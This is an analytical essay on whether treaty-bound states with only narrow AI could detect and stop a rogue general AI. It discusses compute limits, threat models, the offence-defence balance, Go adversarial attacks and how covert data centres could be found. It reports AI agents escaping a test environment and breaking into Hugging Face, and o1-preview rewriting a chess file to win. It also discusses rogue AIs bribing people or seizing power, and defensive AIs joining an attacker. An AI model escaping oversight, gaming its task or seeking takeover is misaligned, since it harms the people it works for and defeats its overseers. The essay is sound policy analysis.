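# Can states limited to narrow AI counter a rogue general AI?

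## The rogue system, the ban and the tools left to the defenders

Several groups have published plans under which governments would halt the development of general artificial intelligence (AI) but keep using narrower kinds. General AI is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, including planning and acting over long tasks in unfamiliar settings. A narrow system can do only one task or work in only one field, such as predicting protein structure or finding flaws in software. A narrow-only regime is an agreement or set of laws that permits narrow systems and forbids building or running general AI above a set level. Under any of these plans, somebody might still build the forbidden system, and the states that complied would have to deal with it using only the tools the agreement allowed.

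Suppose that the United States, China and most other countries have kept to such a regime for five years. One government has secretly held back ten thousand AI chips, trained a general system on them and put it to work. Intruders then begin to appear in the computers that run power grids and hospitals in a dozen other countries. The countries under attack have programs that scan code for flaws, programs that flag odd network traffic, models that help to design vaccines, and intelligence agencies that run image recognition on satellite photographs. They also have many skilled people, but no AI that could plan and run the whole response, because they agreed not to build one. Can they find the system, contain it and shut it down?

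The countries that kept the agreement are compliant states. The government that broke it is a defector, a term that also covers companies and groups, and its hidden programme is a covert project. That project created a rogue AI, which is a general AI that acts against the compliant states, either outside all human control or on a defector's orders. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Bengio, gives a related definition based on possible harm, in which a potentially rogue AI is an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans.

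### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The usual way to tell narrow from general AI is by training. Developers train a narrow system for one task or a small family of tasks, and must retrain it before it can do anything else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) adds a test of predictability. A strong chess program makes moves that no person foresaw (otherwise people could beat it), but all it does is play chess. Nobody can be sure in advance what kinds of things a general system will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and the model developed many abilities that its trainers neither intended nor predicted.

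Whether an AI system acts is separate from how much it can do. Many systems supply information and leave the action to the user. An agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own sequence of actions, and agents vary in how much supervision they need.

Aguirre's main claim is that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine high levels of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). AlphaGo was better than any human, but only at the board game Go. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but does little else. A self-driving car is autonomous, but only at driving. A model that answers questions at expert level without taking any action has breadth and skill but little autonomy. Aguirre thinks people can probably manage all of these systems, though some will take a lot of effort. Until now only humans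 have combined all three properties, and a machine that did so could replace people wholesale, in crime and war as well as in ordinary work.

This helps explain why the defenders in the example are worried. A campaign against a whole country requires all three properties, because the attacker has to pick targets, switch from software to money or persuasion when one route closes, and keep going for weeks without instructions. The compliant states' AI lacks at least one of these properties, so their staff must supply it at human speed.

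The account has a weak spot, which Aguirre partly concedes. Pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and developers may struggle to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. Systems outside the intersection can also be dangerous. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should face tighter rules even if it is narrow and passive. The scheme is therefore a better guide to which systems could slip out of control than to which could help a malicious person, and a rogue AI acting on a defector's orders is partly a problem of malicious use.

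### What a ban would leave legal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of a ban, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a US nonprofit whose researchers argue that superhuman AI built by anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity.

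Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training. They instead limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The right-hand column below shows how long each amount would take on sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres.

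| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, listed methods only | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions | More than two years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited | More than about ten weeks |

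Sixteen H100s are the largest cluster that an owner could keep without declaring it. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run gets half of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wants to train above the ban's threshold in a reasonable time therefore needs a bigger cluster, and states would have to place every bigger cluster in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect.

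The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. The restrictions cover research on methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose models or sharply cut the compute they need, on training spread over many unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips or ways of making them. A technical body staffed by the member states would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Funding, teaching or publishing banned research would also be an offence.

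States may still pursue AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots built for specific jobs. The technical body may also let some projects exceed the training limit. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates, but not cyber defence. A government that wanted a very large model for finding software flaws would have to request an exception under the heading of other safe activities, and either Washington or Beijing could veto it. A veto is plausible because a tool that finds flaws in one's own software can also find them in a rival's.

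Most narrow tools, however, would fall far below the limit. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, took one hundred-thousandth as much. That is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one-fiftieth of the level at which the draft would require even a report. A ban this strict would still allow superhuman tools in many single fields.

The draft is milder than a narrow-only regime in that it stops new general models but leaves the old ones running. Existing services such as ChatGPT could continue on monitored chips, and developers could keep adjusting old models within the limit on further training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so nobody can recall them. The drafters judged this tolerable because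 the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. They warned that limiting training would not be enough if someone trained a model that was dangerous just to run.

Aguirre's own proposal is looser still. It caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI figure, and running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Strict legal liability, and later licensing, would discourage systems that combine the three dangerous properties. Compliant states would keep quite powerful general models, provided that they limited the models' autonomy or could show that the models were controllable.

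### Specialists that rest on general ability

The difference between these proposals matters more because narrow systems are hard to identify in security work. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security professionals. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned variant of the general model GPT-5.4, despite its specialist name and customers. OpenAI made it less likely to refuse security requests and added the ability to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Its underlying knowledge of programming languages, networks and written English comes from general training.

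OpenAI later went further, recommending that most defenders use the general model GPT-5.5 with "trusted access", a scheme that relaxes the model's refusals for approved users. One of its examples involves a published software flaw that lets an attacker run code on someone else's server. Without trusted access, the model declines to write an attack and offers a scanner or detection rules. With it, the model builds a vulnerable server, writes attack code for it and documents how to fix the flaw. The response depends on who is asking, but a thief who copied the weights could try to train the refusals away.

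The line between narrow and general AI can blur in other ways. Some people have called language models narrow because their basic training is to predict the next word. Aguirre rejects this, since predicting text well takes so many different abilities. He also expects that developers working under a compute cap would spend perhaps half their budget on general training and half on a single field, producing a system with superhuman skill in that field and near-human general ability. Engineers can also connect many modest components into a capable, broad system, and an inspector who examined the components one by one might find nothing to object to. Aguirre favours such systems as long as humans can follow and control what the components do.

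From here on, "narrow" AI means a system that cannot take on unrelated work, whatever its label. By this definition, GPT-5.4-Cyber is general AI, and compliant states would have to give it up if it exceeded the permitted level. The strict definition makes the defenders' task harder. It also helps avoid crediting narrow AI with the successes of general models sold as specialist tools.

Under the looser reading, compliant states may keep general models tuned for defence, up to some cap. They could then use these models against a rogue AI of about the same ability, and would be outclassed only by a system well above the cap. But more institutions would hold general weights that an outsider could steal, and inspectors would have to judge what a permitted model is doing from day to day, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new model.

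### Where the adversary could come from

A defector may build a general system that obeys it. MIRI describes how this could happen under a partial ban. Cautious states slow down, a less cautious state outside the agreement carries on, and a few experienced researchers move there. A state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it may decide to race to build it. Member states could cheat by moving their research to a country that inspectors do not visit. Bengio adds that an individual or small group that wants mass death could give a capable system that goal. An obedient system at least has a human chain of command. If other governments know who is behind an attack, they can threaten those people, bargain with them or bomb their data centre.

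In other cases the builders lose control. Bengio explains that a system given an ordinary goal may adopt intermediate goals its makers never wanted. One of his examples is a military AI that is told to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure and comes to treat people as obstacles. A covert project seems a likely place for such an accident, because its builders are in a hurry and cannot ask outsiders to check their work. Its owners also have strong reasons to hide a failure from the states that would need to hear of it first. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during an evaluation and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

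The easiest way to create a rogue system is to start with a copy of an existing model, which requires no large training run. A company could keep a copy when the ban takes effect, a spy or criminal could steal one, or anybody could download a model whose weights are public. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that even closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance of their security. Whoever held the copy could train it further on an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s, using the full 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks by the same calculation as before.

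Running the copy is also feasible on that scale, within limits. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to keep pace with human thought, and that a comparable later model needed a tenth of that. At their rated speed, sixteen H100s could run about five copies of the original GPT-4 or fifty of the later model at that pace. Models that reason at length before answering need hundreds or thousands of times more computing power, so a hidden cluster of this size might run such a model more slowly than a person works. A rogue AI with stolen weights and few chips would be a serious nuisance, and would have a strong reason to acquire more chips.

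### How strong it could be

Whether narrow tools are enough depends heavily on how capable the rogue AI is, and much of the disagreement comes from people imagining AIs of different ability. Three levels of ability are enough to distinguish the cases.

A 2026-grade adversary is about as capable as the best models of late 2026. It comes closest to what Aguirre calls expert-competitive AI, which does most tasks at the level of a human expert but with limited autonomy. Compliant states would know such a system well because their engineers would have worked with similar models before the ban and would remember some of their weaknesses.

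An expert-beating adversary outperforms top specialists in most fields and needs no supervision. Aguirre's example is a criminal syndicate in which a single system hacks, impersonates, spies on and blackmails thousands of victims at once, invents new schemes, and keeps up with police forces that automate much more slowly. No single human has this range of skills, though a large organisation of experts might.

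A superintelligent adversary is far more capable than all human experts, even when they work together. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine, as a bare minimum, many systems that outperform experts, run at a hundred times human speed and coordinate very well. "Superintelligent" here refers only to ability, which leaves open whether a particular defence would hold. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that could successfully destroy humanity. That definition suits a treaty whose purpose is prevention, but it can't be used to judge defences because it assumes that none would work.

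The grades describe a single copy of a system, but the number of copies also matters. Bengio points out that an AI can copy itself to any computer it has access to, and the copies can pool what they learn. A thousand 2026-grade copies could try to break into every hospital network in a country on the same afternoon, even though they would still not be a superintelligence.

### What a defector would start from

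The best general models of late 2026 write and test software, carry out long tasks as agents, and produce attack code for known flaws when their developers allow it. They have also begun to do some of the work of AI research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) describes a test by the AI company Anthropic of how far its models could stand in for its own researchers. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. The ability to do AI research may matter more to a covert project than skill at hacking, because such a project is short of experts and cannot recruit them openly.

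That risk report covers events only up to mid-July 2026. In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on how well the company's successive models predict text before any further training, which is a rough guide to their later strength. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, the newest figures are for three models from August, September and November that Anthropic has not released. The November model is clearly ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest model available to customers. OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased model from November. A thief inside a leading laboratory could therefore steal a better model than any on the market.

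In the same report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the MIRI limit and a tenth of Aguirre's. If the ten thousand chips in the opening example were H100s running at half their rated speed, they would perform that many operations in about four months. The compute needed for a given ability has also been falling by a factor of about three a year.

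A defector would not need to repeat even that much. It could start with a copy of a 2026 model, use it to help design the next one, and use its hidden chips for the improvement. Compliant states would still be running models of the same generation, under supervision, if they had signed something like the MIRI draft, but would have switched them off under a strict narrow-only regime.

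## Whether it takes a general AI to stop a general AI

A state that has switched off its general models still has money, police, armies, most of the world's chips and a stock of narrow systems, some of them superhuman in their own field. Many people who write about AI safety doubt that this would be enough against a superintelligent adversary. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith states this doubt as the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from having a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. Carlsmith finds the hypothesis plausible but not clearly true, and he wants people to look for ways to make it false.

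If only a general AI can stop a general AI, states that comply with a narrow-only regime have given up the only defense that could save them from a superintelligent rogue AI, so prevention has to work every time. If that is false, they might survive an occasional failure.

### An agent to stop an agent

Carlsmith gives the reasoning in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). Filled out a little, it goes like this:

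1. Somebody eventually builds an AI agent, call it A, that is far better than people at hacking, persuasion, military planning and the other skills that bring power.
2. Stopping A in any of these areas takes comparable skill. A superintelligent hacker may call for a superintelligent AI doing cybersecurity, and an army run by AI may call for another one.
3. People working with weaker tools do not have comparable skill.
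4. So only other powerful agents (B, C and D) can keep A from taking over if it tries.

Carlsmith thinks the conclusion will probably come true if AI development continues unabated, and he calls it "worryingly hard to avoid". If it does, the agents that hold A back might also be able to overpower everyone else by coordinating with A. A government that kept a general AI in reserve for emergencies would therefore run the risk of it joining the rogue AI.

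Carlsmith also mentions four things that could make the conclusion false, and all of them would remain available under a ban. AI systems that are not agents might do some of the defending, and so might tools that are not AI, including ones simple enough for people to check. Defence might be much easier than attack in some fields, and people can do some of the work themselves. A cyber-defence system with superhuman skill and no goals of its own would undermine step 3. Step 2 fails wherever a simple barrier can stop a clever attacker. For example, a hacker cannot remotely open a valve that only turns by hand, though they might persuade someone to turn it.

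How often simple barriers win depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully in a field compared with the cost of preventing the attack. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that this balance rarely changes. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that this point is central to how pessimistic to be about defending humanity against a misaligned general AI. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* grants that cheaper defences do some good but warns against expecting innovation alone to put defenders ahead. Cheaper defences protect only those who adopt them, and attackers can switch to other targets.

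The hypothesis concerns superintelligence, but weaker systems could also be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could win if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and coordinated. A ban makes this much harder because it keeps chips scarce. Using the earlier figures for the compute each copy needs, the ten thousand hidden chips in the opening example could run about 67,000 copies of a model comparable to GPT-4 at the pace of human thought. For a model that reasons at length, the number might be between seventy and seven hundred. Even the larger number, though enough to staff an intelligence agency, is far too small to outnumber humanity. Until such a system captured other people's data centres, the compliant states could have far more minds working on the problem than it could. The hypothesis therefore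 looks weak against a 2026-grade adversary, but it becomes more convincing as the adversary's abilities move beyond those of human experts.

### Plans that people would not recognise

In a 2025 essay on restricting what an AI can do, Carlsmith identifies superhuman strategies as the central difficulty. These are plans for gaining power that people could not have thought of, or could not recognise as dangerous while they are under way. Defenders cannot block a plan in advance if nobody can think of it, but they may still notice that something is wrong and step in. If they cannot recognise the danger while the plan is under way, they lose that chance too.

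Examples are hard to give because any plan a writer can invent does not meet half the definition. The closest familiar case is probably the chess engine, whose best moves can look pointless to a grandmaster until much later in the game.

Attackers can overwhelm a defender even without superior intelligence. Carlsmith borrows an example from Owen Cotton-Barratt in which two equally skilled robbers are in a museum, one trying to steal a painting and the other guarding it. The guard could think of any single theft the other might attempt, but there are far too many to block, and most look innocent until it is too late. Narrow AI could help with this kind of problem, because a program does not need strategic skill to search a building plan, or a million lines of code, for every known type of opening.

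Carlsmith expects that hardening the wider world against a superintelligent attacker would take superhuman ability, unless defence has a large natural advantage. That ability might come from people working with a range of less capable, less agentic or more specialised AI systems, rather than from one superintelligent agent. Carlsmith also suggests that some of the benefits of superintelligence might come from systems that are not agents or that are very strong in only a few areas. If compliant states can defend themselves at all against a superintelligent adversary, they will have to rely on something like this combination of people and more limited systems.

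The hard part of relying on narrow AIs is combining their findings. Suppose a rogue AI's plan consists of a minor computer intrusion, a bribe and a lawful order for laboratory equipment. Separate tools monitor the network, the bank transfers and the equipment sales, and each detects only an everyday event. If human analysts have to connect the three events, a plan too subtle for people to recognize can succeed even when each tool is superhuman in its own field. A system that could connect events across any field would already have much of what makes an AI general.

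Some people hope that numbers can make up for this, because a large enough team of slightly weaker minds may be able to do whatever a slightly stronger mind can do. Repeating that step many times would imply that enough weak minds could match a very strong one. A commenter on *How might we solve the alignment problem* replies that enough four-year-olds can lift whatever one five-year-old can lift, and enough five-year-olds can match a six-year-old, but it does not follow that a crowd of four-year-olds could lift a world-record barbell, because they would not all fit around the bar. Some defensive work, such as checking software one file at a time, is easy to divide, but recognizing that a hundred harmless events belong to the same plan may not be.

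Defences are also hard to test. Carlsmith points out that testing a defence against superhuman attacks requires an attacker with superhuman abilities, and compliant states would not have one. Even an equally capable tester could miss something. If Bob tries hard to escape from a prison and fails, Fred may still escape, although he is no cleverer, because he thinks of something else. Carlsmith suggests having testers attempt each step of an escape separately, so that success at one step does no harm. Defenders could also give human testers stolen passwords and complete building plans to make up for some of the missing skill.

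Physical delays help the defenders. Carlsmith notes that thinking is only one constraint on what a superintelligence could achieve, because experiments and construction also take time. Where those other constraints dominate, being vastly cleverer than people is less of an advantage over being slightly cleverer. This should apply to attacks too. Cell cultures need time to grow and chip factories take years to build, so even a brilliant plan may require months of physical work that people could discover.

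### When one defeat is enough

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, raises a different difficulty in a post on whether AI used for defence could beat AI used for attack. Security planners often rely on the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of defence has holes, but an attacker must get through all the layers and the holes rarely line up. Under the Observatory's "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in a single domain and winning there is enough for takeover. In its hypothetical case, an AI escapes from training, persuades a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again.

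This is close to a tautology, so the dispute is over which fields are "sufficient". The Observatory thinks making an extremely deadly biological weapon plausibly qualifies, though it admits nobody knows how strong an AI would have to be in any one field. Wrecking power grids is a weaker candidate. It would kill many people, but a rogue AI trying to keep running needs electricity too, and countries have rebuilt grids before. An attacker aiming only for mass death has more ways to succeed than one aiming to rule.

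The Observatory also assumes that the defenders control AI systems as powerful as the attacker's. Even then it considers the outcome uncertain, partly because a defensive AI must obey the law, while an offensive AI can spread to any server it can hack and pay people with stolen money. Defenders also have advantages, including lawful funds, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Under a ban, compliant states would keep those advantages but lack an equally powerful AI, so they would start from a worse position than the one the Observatory analysed.

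The more fields the defenders must hold, the more likely they are to lose at least one. Suppose a rogue AI needs to win in only one of four fields, and the defenders have a 95% chance of holding each. If the chances are independent, the defenders hold all four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten fields, the probability falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Multiplying probabilities can also work against the attacker. Suppose a successful attack takes five steps and the defenders have a 20% chance of catching each one. The attacker then completes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the attack fails about two times out of three even though the defenders will probably miss any given step.

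Defenders can stop an attack by interrupting any one of its steps, so their chance of success depends on how likely they are to catch each step and how many steps there are. To have a 95% chance of stopping a five-step attack, they must catch each step 45% of the time. For a ten-step attack, 26% is enough. Adding steps to an attack, for instance by requiring a second signature or in-person delivery, can therefore substitute for better detection.

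All these figures assume that the events are independent. The right-hand column below shows how far each result could move if the events were linked but their individual probabilities stayed the same.

| Case | If independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Four fields, each held with 95% probability: all hold | 81% | 80% to 95% |
| Ten fields, each held with 95% probability: all hold | 60% | 50% to 95% |
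| Five steps, each caught with 20% probability: attacker completes all five | 33% | 0% to 80% |

A shared weakness helps a defender that needs all ten fields to hold, but hurts one that needs only one of five detectors to work. If one flaw in a widely used program is the only thing that can break any of the fields, they all hold or all fail together, and all ten hold 95% of the time. But if the five detectors have the same blind spot, an attacker that gets past one gets past them all, and its chance of success rises from 33% to 80%. A government that bought the same narrow tool for every layer of its defence would push an attacker's chance of success towards 80%.

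The calculation also treats the attacker's choices as random, but a real attacker chooses where to strike. The 81% figure fits an attacker that can try all four fields or knows which one is weak. An attacker that has one attempt and doesn't know where the weakness is succeeds 5% of the time. Good reconnaissance raises that to 19%, so defenders gain a lot by keeping their weak points secret.

Repeated attempts matter even more. An attacker with a 33% chance per attempt has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries. The attacker will eventually get through if defenders only block the steps they catch, but may get only one try if catching a step leads them to the system and they shut down every copy.

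Even the 20% figure depends on people or their tools being able to recognise a dangerous step. If every step of a superhuman strategy looks harmless, the chance of catching each one may be close to zero, and extra steps would then barely raise the chance of detecting the strategy.

### Arguments that narrow tools could suffice

The fullest case for doing without general agents predates today's large language models. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that people have been too quick to picture advanced AI as a mind with goals. He describes AI systems as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks. As AI takes over more of the tasks involved in AI research, developers can produce new services faster, until the services together cover nearly everything. Drexler calls this model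 comprehensive AI services. In a talk recorded in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role here as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The technology as a whole is not an agent, though some of the services may be.

Drexler's most important claim for this argument is that superintelligent performance in every field does not require a superintelligent general agent. He argues that even engineering design, a demanding kind of planning, divides into distinct tasks that do not need an agent. In strategy, advisory systems could likewise propose options, with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to people. In a national defence, for example, one system could list the ways into a hospital network and another could estimate the damage from each, while officials decided which to close first.

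If this happened, a rogue agent would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent capabilities in other forms. It could still do harm, but it would not be the only source of superhuman work. This is an objection to step 3 of Carlsmith's argument. But Drexler writes that the services would mitigate the problem of controlling general AI, not solve it, and that they could also help people build dangerous agents and strengthen bad actors.

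A narrow-only regime would also have trouble permitting the collection of AI services that Drexler describes, because the collection is general by design even if each service might pass as narrow. His later retrospective, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. The collection would be a very large version of the composite systems that Aguirre favours, and an inspector who judged it as a whole would have to forbid it. Drexler's services also multiply because AI automates AI research, and the MIRI draft restricts much of that research. Compliant states would have far fewer services than Drexler had in mind, with people filling the gaps at human speed. Drexler gives good reasons to think that defence without general agents could be strong, but much weaker reasons to think that it would still be strong under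 a strict ban.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin suggests using narrow AI to prevent the creation of a superintelligence. Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed an "AI Nanny", a superintelligent system that would watch over the world and stop anyone from building something more dangerous. Turchin objects that such a nanny would be hard to control, since making a superintelligence safe is the original problem. He instead proposes a temporary worldwide surveillance state run with narrow AI. A nuclear power's intelligence services would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, then use that advantage to monitor everyone who might create a superintelligence.

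Turchin's system bears only indirectly on Carlsmith's hypothesis, because it is supposed to act before there is a superintelligent agent to fight. It suggests how narrow AI could keep an attacker from becoming strong enough for the hypothesis to apply. Specialised software is good at finding patterns across millions of records, and the police would not need to outsmart a superintelligence that did not yet exist. The political drawbacks are huge. A single power would have to dominate all the others, which would have every reason to resist, and people everywhere would live under close surveillance. A treaty among rivals could provide some of the same monitoring, but no single power could force the others to comply, so there would be gaps wherever a government refused to cooperate.

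A more general reason for optimism is that the defenders would start with nearly all the world's resources. Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of those resources and humans the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could then expect to keep about 99% of their influence over the future. Imagine dividing the humans into 99 groups, each holding as many resources as the AI and just as good at gaining influence. Nothing would favour the AI over any one group, so all hundred parties could expect equal shares, and the AI would get 1%.

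The name comes from a proof in game theory about symmetrical games, such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any move and then follow that method as if going second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a method. Christiano's assumption extends this idea to the wider world. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, humans with similar resources have a comparable strategy.

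A defector with ten thousand chips would begin with far less than 1% of the world's resources. By Christiano's argument, this favors compliant states only if each human group is as skilled as the AI, and under a ban the humans have given up the AI that could make them so. The argument does not show how large an advantage in resources makes up for a given disadvantage in skill.

The copying can fail for other reasons too. People cannot imitate a strategy they do not recognise, and a law-abiding government will not imitate theft. Some strategies also inherently favour one side. People need food, air and functioning hospitals, so a released disease harms them and leaves software untouched. An attacker whose only goal is destruction does not need lasting influence.

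### What chess and Go show

A large enough advantage in resources can beat skill. A club player with a king and queen will beat the best chess engine if the engine has only its king, because no move can save the engine. A rogue AI with few chips, no allies and every government looking for it might be in a similar position.

On equal terms, specialised chess programs have been far stronger than general models. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general language models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, put o3's strength at about 1,200 on the Elo rating scale, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, a free chess engine that runs on an ordinary phone, is rated around 3,600. The Elo formula gives the weaker side an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game, where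 *d* is the rating difference, so a gap of 2,400 points implies about one point in a million games. This estimate is rough, because nobody has checked the formula at such distances and human and computer ratings are not strictly comparable, but Stockfish is clearly much stronger than o3.

General models have advanced a long way since then, so those ratings are out of date. They still show that broad intelligence does not bring mastery of every field, and that a cheap specialist system can outperform a much broader one within its specialty. This supports using narrow tools for well-defined jobs. But a general agent does not have to rely on its own chess ability, because it can download Stockfish and play the engine's moves.

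A general AI can also attack something other than the game. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told models to beat Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview rewrote the file that recorded the position to give itself a winning game, though nobody had suggested this. Stockfish was still a much better player, but its developers had not built it to guard a file. A narrow defender may have the same problem. For example, a rogue AI that cannot beat a fraud detector can try bribing the person who reads the detector's alerts.

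Research on Go suggests that a narrow AI can have weaknesses even within its own field. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by steering games into kinds of positions that KataGo had rarely encountered. In the best-known version, KataGo forms a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the stones. The same method worked against other superhuman Go programs, and a strong human player could learn it and win without a computer's help.

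Attempts at repair have been disappointing. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three remedies: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the repaired program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the repaired programs had learned to handle particular examples but not the general pattern.

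A narrow system's high average skill is therefore poor evidence that it will hold up against an opponent that studies it. Defenders who rely on a fixed model to spot malicious software or suspicious purchases should expect a capable attacker to look for a weakness like the one the ring exploited in Go. But the Go attackers could play an enormous number of practice games against the program they wanted to beat. A rogue AI would need the defenders' model, or a close copy, to practise in private. Defenders can make that harder by keeping their tools secret, using several different ones and changing them often, but a widely sold commercial product offers little of this protection.

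People can also cover for a narrow AI's blind spots. A human player who knows about the ring can see it forming, and could have saved KataGo by overruling a few of its moves. This favours pairing people with narrow tools over letting the tools run alone, at least where events move slowly enough for a person to intervene and a person can recognise the danger.

The Go results suggest that the attacker could be vulnerable too, since the program that beat KataGo was narrow and a much weaker player. If a rogue AI began as a copy of a known model, defenders who had the same model could search for inputs that confuse it. That would be hard under a regime that had destroyed every copy. A general agent may also be harder to fool the same way twice, since it could notice that it was losing and change its approach, which the fixed KataGo could not do.

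Chess and Go leave out much of what would decide a real conflict. Their players start with equal forces, see the whole board and take turns, whereas compliant states would have most of the resources and might not know that an attack had begun. The Go attacker could lose any number of practice games without consequence, but a rogue AI that failed at an intrusion might reveal its location. Both games also allow only moves on the board, so they don't test whether a player can combine a small intrusion, a bribe and a lawful purchase into one plan, or whether a defender with separate specialist tools could recognise that plan in time.

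## Finding and stopping a covert project

Defenders have their best chance before they have a general AI to outwit. While a covert project is still collecting chips, people run it, and they need electricity, suppliers, staff and money. How much of this outsiders can notice depends largely on how big the project has to be.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what developers get from an H100 when they train at 16-bit precision. The MIRI draft assumes a low-precision rate two and a half times as high. At the 16-bit rate, a thousand chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the draft bans training, in about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time takes 100,000 chips.

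An allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP is generous for a 2026 model, since most of that year's Claude models took less. Anthropic's Kaplan adds that public estimates of those models' training compute have typically been too high, so an agency relying on them would look for a bigger building than the project needs.

The table lists these training times alongside what a passer-by or a satellite could see. The power and cooling figures come mainly from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which works out how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it shrinks.

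| H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 79 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 290 days | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
| 100,000 | 130 MW or more | 7 hours | 29 days | Cooling plant on an industrial scale |

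### Power, heat and buildings

Governments and private firms can photograph any country from orbit without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could find most data centres of about 10,000 H100 chips if nobody had tried to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. A thousand chips need only the kind of chiller that many businesses have, and a hundred fit in a shipping container.

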